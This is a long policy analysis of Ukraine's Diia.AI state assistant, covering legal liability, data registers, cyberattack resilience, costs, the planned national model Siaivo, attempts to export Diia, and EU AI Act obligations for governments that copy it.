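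The government planned to have a new commission working by the end of 2026. Bill 6177, which would create it, dates from 2021 and had not reached the next stage in parliament by late October, so the commission will almost certainly miss that date. Ihor Rozkladai, deputy director of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, expects that setting it up will be very difficult in present conditions, partly because of the cost. He also wants the commission to protect access to public information, which helped journalists expose corruption under former president Viktor Yanukovych.

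A similar conflict has arisen over leaks from state registers. Bill 10242 would make spreading restricted register data punishable by two to five years in prison during martial law, according to Закон і Бізнес's *За поширення даних з реєстрів хочуть давати до 5 років* (2026). Its supporters argue that current law doesn't directly punish such leaks. Media and civil society groups reply that the wording could cover journalism, because it exempts only official anti-corruption whistleblowers. An employee who showed a reporter that Diia was mishandling people's records might not be exempt.

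### What can a user do after a mistake?

The remedy depends on where the mistake came from. If an income certificate shows the wrong figure, the error is probably in the tax data, because Gemini doesn't write the document. The user can demand a correction under the data protection act, normally from the agency that keeps the record. Diia can then issue a new certificate.

The government is trying to reduce such errors. ЮРЛІГА's *Персональні дані фізосіб звірятимуть автоматично в держреєстрах* (2026) describes an experiment in which software will automatically compare and synchronise personal data across state registers, using the national demographic register as the base. This should catch many outdated names and addresses, but it could also copy errors from the demographic register into the others, so people will need a quick way to dispute changes.

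Wrong advice is harder to put right than a faulty document. Someone who misses a grant deadline because of a bad answer can press "dislike" or leave a comment, which may help later users but won't reopen the grant. If they write to Diia's support service, the AI support consultant will probably reply first.

Users harmed by the assistant's advice could also go to court. Ukraine's constitution entitles people to compensation for harm caused by unlawful decisions, actions or inaction of state bodies. The claimant would need to persuade a judge that a chatbot's advice counted as an action of the ministry, that it was unlawful and that it caused the loss. The ministry could answer that the service was an open beta and that the official rules were available elsewhere. Few people would sue over a small grant. Anyone who did would need a copy of the conversation, so letting people download their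 chats would help.

The April recommendations offer guidance on liability, but they aren't law, so a court wouldn't have to follow them. For systems at level II, the user who confirms an action is responsible for it. At level III, where the recommendations place Diia.AI, the supervisor is responsible, which presumably means the ministry. This is fairer than holding users responsible, because they can't see the model's instructions or check its sources.

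A week after the app launch, razomua.media criticised the ministry for publishing neither an error rate nor a procedure for appealing against the agent's decisions. It warned that an error that would be a technical bug elsewhere could have legal consequences in a government service. It expected the need for an independent audit to become a political issue if the number of services grew from three to dozens.

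The number hasn't grown much, which may be why the pressure has stayed low. The ministry's best answer so far is the April recommendation that people should be able to reach a human operator. A chat button for this, with a case number and a reply deadline, would be a good start on an appeal procedure.

### Attacks on the registers

Diia fetches data from separate registers, which limits what a thief could take from any one system but makes Diia depend on all of them. On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukrainian officials blamed on Russia disabled registers run by the Ministry of Justice, including those for births and marriages, property and companies. Diia services that used these registers stopped working, and full recovery took about a month.

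The attack came nine months before Diia.AI opened. If a similar attack happened now, the assistant could probably still explain services but not complete them. Users would need to be told this clearly, because an assistant that kept accepting orders would add to the confusion.

Koval told WIRED Greece that the digital ministry's security centre monitors the whole Diia ecosystem around the clock and stops attacks before they reach it. That may be true of Diia's own systems, but the 2024 attackers targeted another ministry's registers, and Diia.AI cannot be more reliable than the agencies that supply its data.

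### People outside Diia

According to Koval, BankID and biometric documents cover 97% of Ukrainian adults, so nearly all adults could in principle prove their identity online. But she also says that Diia reaches only a little over 70% of citizens over 14. Some of the rest don't want it, while others have no suitable phone, live under occupation or don't feel confident online.

Experience with AI was also uneven. In Kantar's January 2024 survey, 54.3% of Ukrainians said they didn't use AI and 29.1% said they did. Use has surely risen a lot since then. In the same survey, 34.1% trusted text written by AI and 25.4% didn't, which suggests that many people would accept a wrong answer without checking it.

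Koval's answer is to offer voice access on both the portal and the ministry's telephone hotline. She said in May that the ministry was adding an AI assistant to the hotline. The hotline could help more of the excluded group because callers need only an ordinary phone, while voice on the portal still requires a login and an internet connection.

The assistant's topic limits may also exclude people who are already online. It does not answer questions about politics or the war, which is sensible for a government chatbot. But razomua.media worried that it might also refuse questions about payments for people displaced from occupied areas, which are hard to separate from the war. The ministry could check this with a few dozen test questions written by displaced people.

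Anyone the assistant can't help can instead see an official at an administrative service centre. Koval told WIRED Greece that the ministry had "removed the human factor" from services wherever it could, because people in a crisis can't wait weeks. This is a clear improvement for routine certificates, but a person whose record is wrong, or whose circumstances don't fit any listed service, may still need someone with the authority to change the outcome.

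## What would another government need to copy it?

Another government could probably build an assistant like Diia.AI in months if it already had connected registers, a digital login for most adults and a common platform for online services. Without them, it would need years of work before an assistant could deliver many services. No government appears to have adopted Diia.AI so far, and earlier efforts to export Diia itself led to much more interest than actual use.

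### The groundwork

David Eaves argues that Ukraine succeeded because of the work it did before the app, and this applies even more strongly to the assistant. He told the BBC that AI is like a Ferrari, which needs good roads. Suppose another country bought access to the same Gemini model, and a resident asked for an income certificate. The model would interpret the request as well as it does in Ukraine. But if the tax office kept its records in a system that no other agency could query, the assistant couldn't order the certificate, and without a secure login for residents, it couldn't safely show them the result.

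The table lists what Diia.AI depends on. The times are rough estimates for a country that starts with little.

| Condition | What Ukraine has | Can a government buy it? | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers that exchange data | The Trembita exchange, though some old registers are still hard to connect | The software, yes; accurate records, only partly | Years |
| Digital identity | BankID and biometric documents, which cover 97% of adults | The software, yes; its reach depends on banks and identity documents | Years, or months where banks already serve most adults |
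| Common service platform | Liquio, which runs the portal | Yes | Months to install, longer to move services onto it |
| Developers | About 300,000, by Oleksandr Bornyakov's estimate | Yes, but at a higher price in most rich countries | Months to hire, years to train |
| A ministry with political backing | A digital ministry since 2019, led for over six years by an ally of the president | No | Depends on politics |
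| Urgency | The war | No | Not something to plan for |

Getting the registers in order usually takes the longest. A government can install exchange software fairly quickly, but someone still has to decide which of two recorded addresses is right, and parliament may first have to allow agencies to share the data. Piret Hirv leads data management work at the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments. Plantera's *What Public AI can contribute to the future of AI-enabled public services* quotes her as saying that government data infrastructure is often "a mess". In one EU-funded project, every regional administration had fragmented registers and no central plan for its data.

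Hirv thinks governments shouldn't wait until their data is clean, because that would take too long, and Ukraine's experience supports her. The ministry launched the assistant with one certificate, from a register that worked, while other registers still had problems. A country with one good register could do the same, though its assistant might then offer only one service for a long time, as Ukraine's portal assistant has.

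Digital identity depends partly on things outside the government's control. BankID works because banks have already verified their customers' identities, so the state can rely on those checks instead of verifying everyone in person. A country where many adults have no bank account would need another method, such as electronic identity cards, and would have to persuade people to use it.

Access to experienced developers affects the price more than the development time. Foreign companies have outsourced software projects to Ukraine for 20 years, so the ministry could hire people with experience of large systems at local wages. Bornyakov's estimate that Britain would have paid five or ten times as much for Diia implies a British cost of between $25 million and $100 million.

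A government can create a digital ministry by decree, but other ministries may ignore it. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* credits Ukraine's progress partly to its digital ministry's leadership and to a network of chief digital transformation officers, who are responsible for digital work in other parts of the government. These posts are easy to create, but they are only useful if someone powerful supports the officers when an agency refuses to open its register.

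Koval emphasises urgency more than any other condition, but other countries should not want to copy it. Eaves also thinks the war helped, because delivering a service quickly became more important than following rules that can hinder a bureaucracy. But some of those rules protect people. A peacetime government would probably have to publish a privacy assessment and an appeal procedure before launch, which would take time but improve the service.

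In an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, Gulsanna Mamediieva also described Ukraine's digital transformation as "a replicable blueprint". Her first lesson is to redesign services from the ground up, as the ministry did, instead of putting the old paperwork online. This is good advice, but it is a way of working that each country would have to apply to its own services, with its own laws and registers.

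The e-Governance Academy's *Supporting regional entrepreneurship through the adoption of innovative technologies* (2026) advises European regions on using AI and includes Diia.AI as one of four international cases. It recommends making the "integration layer", which connects separate systems, a priority and treats technical independence as a long-term aim.

### Does it need Silicon Valley?

Koval writes that innovation doesn't require a Silicon Valley. Fedorov drew almost the opposite lesson from the same product. In an interview for Google's website, he said, "The key lesson is simple: work closely with technology partners," and named Google as the strategic one. He had reason to be generous to Google there, but his account fits the facts better.

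The dependence includes computing power as well as the model. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси*, the ministry met Google in June 2026 to discuss, among other things, servers for the AI agent in Diia. The app agent had just gained three million users in a month, so the ministry may simply have needed more capacity.

Ukraine is not unusual in relying on outside companies. Auditors from 12 other countries found that all of their governments did so for cloud services. A government that wants to copy Diia.AI would benefit from working out how much trouble it would be in if its supplier raised prices, withdrew the model or stopped serving the country.

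Felix Sieker, who works on technology policy at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, told Plantera that the fees for leading models are acceptable so far but could rise once governments depend on them. He compares this to European administrations' reliance on Microsoft Office. He thinks governments neither can nor should own everything, and by sovereignty he means having a choice of suppliers.

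Diia.AI's design leaves Ukraine some choice of language model. The registers, the login and the software that issues certificates belong to the Ukrainian side, and a different model could be used to order the same certificate. Switching models might take weeks or months, but it would be much easier than replacing the registers.

Suddenly losing access to the model would be worse. The assistant would stop working, but people could still order the certificate from the portal's menu, as they did before September 2025. A government should keep that menu as long as it depends on a foreign model, even if most people come to prefer the chat.

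### What did it cost, and who paid?

The ministry and its partners don't appear to have published the cost of Diia.AI. Bornyakov's figure of $5 million to $10 million is for developing Diia itself, and he gave it before the assistant opened.

Google's fees were probably a small part of the total. Google charges by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Its list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that Diia.AI may use, has been $0.30 per million tokens a customer sends and $2.50 per million the model writes. Suppose each message to Diia.AI, together with the service descriptions and retrieved documents, came to 5,000 tokens, and each reply to 500. The two million messages the portal assistant received in nine months would then have cost about $5,500.

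This estimate is only an illustration. A newer model could cost several times as much, and Google may have given the ministry a discount. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the bill would still be less than the salaries of a small team. If the app's three million first-month users had sent six messages each, the same assumptions would give a bill of about $50,000. Sieker's concern about rising prices is therefore less serious for a government running an assistant like this one than for a government that uses AI in all its offices.

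Most of the money must have gone on people, including the ministry's staff, Kitsoft's developers and security specialists. Foreign aid paid for some of this work. East Europe Foundation's *AI Assistant on the Diia Portal* (2025) says experts from the Swiss-Ukrainian EGAP programme contributed to the portal assistant. EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones* also credits a British aid project, UK DIGIT, with "expert support" for the app agent. Neither notice gives an amount or explains what the experts did, so it is hard to tell whether Ukraine could have managed without them.

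Donors paid for more of the groundwork. The EU's DT4UA project, which ran from November 2022 to December 2025, had a budget of €17.4 million, according to *European Union Supports Ukraine’s Digital Path to the EU*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Among other things, the project brought Ukraine's electronic signatures into line with EU rules, so people can use Diia's signature on documents with European partners.

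That project alone cost more than Bornyakov's estimate for all of Diia. The two figures don't contradict each other, because some of the project's money paid for services outside Diia and his estimate probably covers only software development. But a government that budgeted $10 million to copy Diia would run short. The e-Governance Academy, which carried out DT4UA with the ministry, also recommends Diia.AI as a case to learn from. It knows the system well, but it is describing the results of its own work.

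### Siaivo and the AI Factory

Ukraine's plan to depend less on Google has two main parts. Siaivo ("radiance") is the planned national language model. The AI Factory is a state computing centre that could run Siaivo and other models inside Ukraine.

InternetUA reported in August that the mobile operator Kyivstar was responsible for Siaivo's infrastructure, financing and organisation. The developers are training Google's Gemma 3 further on Ukrainian material from about 90 state bodies, universities, media organisations and research institutions. The state archives alone had supplied more than ten terabytes of material, some of it still on paper. A committee of more than 70 specialists assesses the model's language, knowledge of culture and history, handling of ethics and law, and scientific and technical answers.

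The team is also adapting the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to break Ukrainian words into more pieces. A better one would make the model faster and cheaper to run in Ukrainian, regardless of its effect on answer quality.

In June 2026, Економічна правда reported that Siaivo had missed its original schedule and was now due to launch in November. The same month, Главком's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026) reported that the model had entered closed beta testing. By August the ministry was aiming to finish a test version by the end of December and open it to the public in January 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*.

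In November the project was still looking for volunteers to compare scanned documents with the text software had extracted. They would correct mistakes, add missing lines and separate merged table cells, InternetUA reported. This doesn't necessarily mean the January date will slip too, since the developers could use the corrected pages in a later version. But it suggests that a national model needs a lot of manual work, even when another company has built the base model.

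Diia.AI doesn't use Siaivo yet. The ministry plans to use it later for Diia.AI, the school platform Mriia and tools for analysing legislation. There is no sign that Diia.AI runs on the AI Factory, where staff were still comparing models in August.

Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, gave two reasons for the plan in a June interview with 24 Канал. His main reason is to keep Ukrainians' data in Ukraine. He also wants models to be trained on more Ukrainian text. Russian-language material is more plentiful online, so some Russian propaganda gets into training data.

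But Kyslyi also made an argument that weakens the case for a national model. He said that open models were already good enough for most tasks, and that the information a model could draw on increasingly mattered more. His example was Gemma 4, which gives fairly good answers without any Ukrainian training. Siaivo is built on the previous version of Gemma. If a free model connected to the right documents can already explain how to apply for a grant, most governments could skip the national model and spend the money on the documents.

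Ukraine may still have good reasons to continue. The developers plan to publish both Siaivo and the Ukrainian datasets, and the datasets would still be useful for training newer models. A country whose language has much less text online could benefit even more from such a project, but like Ukraine, it could open an assistant before finishing it.

The AI Factory would do more to make Ukraine independent, because Google can end access to Gemini in its cloud but can't switch off a copy of Gemma running on the government's own machines. But the factory is a joint initiative with NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, so Ukraine would be replacing some of its dependence on Google with dependence on another Silicon Valley company. That dependence is less of a problem, because chips keep working after their maker stops selling them.

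The factory isn't cheap either. UNN reported that the state enterprise Diia's tender for it was worth 225 million, presumably in hryvnias, which would be about $5 million. UNN also raised questions about a bidder's business connections. A small country would need many uses for the equipment to justify the price, when a commercial model for one assistant costs so little.

Kyivstar has separately agreed with the Ministry of Economy to explore building a "sovereign" data centre for AI, with backing from its foreign parent company, Veon (Telecompaper's *Kyivstar signs MoU with Ukraine govt to work on AI infrastructure*). The memorandum is only an early step towards building one, and neither side had linked it to Diia.AI.

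### Who has adopted Diia so far?

Ukraine began offering Diia to other countries well before Diia had an AI assistant, so there has been time to learn how easily they can adopt the platform.

| What Ukraine offered | When | Who showed interest | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diia's design and experience | January 2023 | Estonia, for an app called mRiik | A state app connected to Estonia's own systems |
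| Help with building similar systems, backed by the US | January 2023 | Colombia, Kosovo and Zambia, among others | Apparently no national app built on Diia |
| Diia's source code | March 2024 | Open to anyone | Apparently no national government running it |
| Diia.AI | Since September 2025 | Several admirers | No announced adopter |

The best example is Estonia, which in January 2023 announced mRiik, a state app modelled on Diia, although Ukraine had earlier learned much about digital government from Estonia. The app Estonia eventually released is part of eesti.ee, its existing national portal.

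Estonia seems to have borrowed the idea of putting documents and services into one convenient app more than the software behind it. It already had its own registers, data exchange and digital identity, so it needed little else. This is encouraging for equally well-prepared countries, but it doesn't show much about what a country without those systems could do with Diia.

At Davos in January 2023, Samantha Power, then head of the US aid agency USAID, announced $650,000 to help less prepared countries build on Ukraine's experience. That could pay for advisers and plans, but it was about 4% of the budget of DT4UA, the EU project that supported Ukraine alone. The effort lost its sponsor when the US government closed USAID in 2025.

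Ukraine published Diia's source code, so any government could study or adapt it without paying for a licence. But the code is written for Ukrainian documents, registers and laws. Another country would have to replace most of its connections to these, and might find it easier to write its own app. The code was released about 18 months before Diia.AI opened, so it couldn't have included the assistant.

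Diia.Engine, a low-code platform that Ukrainian agencies use to build registers and services, is a better candidate for reuse because it is more general than the app. The Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, presents it as suitable for replication "across institutions and borders". It adds that connecting the platform to existing systems often requires updating older registers.

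The Ukrainian government has treated the EU's listing of Diia.Engine as proof of the platform's potential abroad. According to Digital State UA's *Diia.Engine recognized by the EU as a leading GovTech innovation*, the European Commission selects only the most promising and scalable tools for its observatory, Public Sector Tech Watch. But in the call for its 2026 award, the observatory promised to publish the solutions that administrations submitted (Public Sector Tech Watch's *Best Cases Award* (2026)). If the same applied to Diia.Engine, the listing shows mainly that someone submitted it.

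Diia.AI could have won its 2025 award without anyone checking whether another country could use it, if the rules that year were similar to the 2026 rules in the call. Under the 2026 rules, staff shortlist entries using information the applicants provide, and Commission officials then choose the winners. Scalability and reuse together count for 10% of the score, compared with 25% for impact and 25% for testing and implementation, and pilots can win too.

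Foreign governments' interest rarely leads to a sale. Valeriia Ionan, a deputy minister until 2025, describes a typical case in her November column, 24 Канал's *Украинские IT-компании могут создать аналог "Дии" для других стран* (2026). A Ukrainian company presents its technology to a foreign government. The officials are interested and the meeting goes well, but no contract follows, possibly, she writes, because the company has explained what it can build but not what would change for the country. Ionan believes Ukraine can still turn its experience into an international business, but she described this as the next task, six months after Koval's op-ed.

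LiquioAI, a separate EU-funded assistant from Kitsoft, is the closest thing to an export of Diia.AI's design. If a foreign administration tests it and publishes the results, those results will be better evidence than any of the awards that the design can serve as a model for other governments.

### What the ministry's own AI centre says

The strongest evidence against "ready-made" comes from the ministry. The European Commission's profile of Diia.AI, as Apolitical summarises it, lists several difficulties that the ministry's AI Centre of Excellence expects as use of the assistant grows:

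- keeping the system fast and reliable, which will need continued investment
- the long-term cost, capacity and sovereignty questions of relying on a model that runs outside government
- documentation and governance work that is still needed before anyone can reuse the system elsewhere
- further work to bring it fully into line with European regulations

The third of these contradicts Koval, because a blueprint consists of documentation. Another government would need descriptions of how the gateway recognises names, how the service layer restricts Gemini, which tests the team runs before a release and what problems it ran into. Ukraine has published the general design, but not enough detail for another team to rebuild the system.

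Apolitical wrote its summary after November 2025 and before the portal gained voice support in July 2026. The ministry may have completed some of the documentation since then but hasn't announced it. Completing the documentation would cost little compared with building Siaivo and would probably help other countries more.

### What would the EU's AI Act require?

An EU government that copied Diia.AI would have to follow the EU's 2024 AI Act. The duties it imposes depend on what a system does, so one assistant could fall under several sets of rules.

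| Function | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to people, for example to take an order for a certificate | Tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Writing or speaking replies | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial | 2 August 2026, with extra time proposed for existing systems |
| Using AI to judge who is entitled to essential benefits | Meet the full "high-risk" requirements, including human oversight and tested accuracy | 2 August 2026 in the original Act; the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
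| Matching people to benefits with fixed rules that officials wrote | Probably none, because this isn't AI as the Act defines it | Not applicable |

The burden would be light for what Diia.AI does now. Ordering an income certificate doesn't involve judging anyone's rights, and people can already tell from the name "Diia.AI" that they are talking to an AI.

The requirements for high-risk systems are much heavier. Before using such a system, the government would need a process for finding and reducing risks, technical documentation, automatic logs and a way for staff to overrule the AI. A public body would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Under the 2024 text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, but a government that starts now shouldn't rely on that deadline.

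Whether the Act applies to a proactive service could depend on how the service identifies people. If software simply checks that a family has a newborn child and hasn't claimed the birth payment, the Act probably doesn't apply. If a language model is used to estimate from the family's records which benefits they might qualify for, a regulator could reasonably treat this as evaluating eligibility. The government could avoid most of the burden by using ordinary rules to find the families and AI only to explain the benefit, which would also make the service easier to check.

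The government couldn't leave all this to Google, because an organisation that has an AI system developed and offers it under its own name counts as the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties. Google has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, including giving information about the model to those who build on it.

Ukraine isn't an EU member, so the Act doesn't generally bind its ministries. But the Act can apply to a provider outside the EU when people use its system's output in the EU, where millions of Ukrainians live. It might therefore apply to Diia.AI when a refugee in Warsaw orders a certificate from the assistant, though no regulator seems to have pursued this. Ukraine will have to adopt equivalent rules before it joins the EU anyway. In June, Glavcom reported that a working group would draft the country's own AI law by the end of 2026.

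### What other governments have gained from AI

Governments that want to copy Ukraine should also ask whether AI in public services has been worth the investment elsewhere. The most useful comparison is an audit by the national audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. The audit, which didn't include Ukraine, ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and compared answers to more than 92 questions.

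The published summaries differ slightly on the result. According to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), AI has not yet significantly improved service quality, sped up decisions or lowered costs. EUROSAI, the organisation of European audit offices, is more positive in the joint report, *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which says that many countries report productivity improvements but that governments are introducing AI faster than they can prove its effects.

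An agency may believe that it is saving time without having measured the savings. Auditors found that governments often had no regular way of evaluating their projects, and that those that did mostly measured efficiency. Fewer looked at the quality of the service, the performance of the model or the risks. Ukraine's figures for Diia.AI have similar gaps.

The audit covers AI across government, including internal tools, and the countries sent their last answers in October 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of the projects would probably do better today. But the auditors' main explanations had little to do with the models. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. All had some policy on sharing data between agencies, but legal barriers, incompatible systems and poor data still got in the way. Public bodies surveyed by the National Audit Office of Estonia also mentioned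 not knowing what AI could do for them and having difficulty with legal and data protection rules.

Fewer than half of the countries could identify a clear budget for AI. Ukraine is therefore fairly typical in not saying what Diia.AI costs, but this leaves other governments without a figure to plan with. EUROSAI recommends a minimum set of figures that every project should report. A government copying Diia.AI could collect these from the first day, when it costs least, by recording what people asked for and whether they received it.

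### What is cheap to copy

Three of Ukraine's choices would be useful even to a government that lacks most of the groundwork.

Another government could start with the services that people request most, which it can find in the records of its portal or telephone line. It should also check whether software can complete each service without an official's decision. A popular certificate that depends on one reliable register is a much better start than a popular benefit that a commission has to approve.

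Another government would also need to keep identity data away from the model. The software for this is not expensive, but it has to work in the local language, so the government should test it before launch and publish how many names it missed. The government should also let ordinary software write the official document, as Ukraine does. The e-Governance Academy similarly recommends combining AI, whose answers can vary, with safeguards that always behave the same way.

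Finally, a government would need to describe its services in a form that software can read, as Ukraine does with the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is an open standard that works with many companies' models, so a government could later replace Gemini without rewriting the descriptions. Writing them may also expose problems, such as two offices that ask for different documents for the same certificate. An agency can begin with a single service, and the staff who process its forms already know most of what the description must contain.
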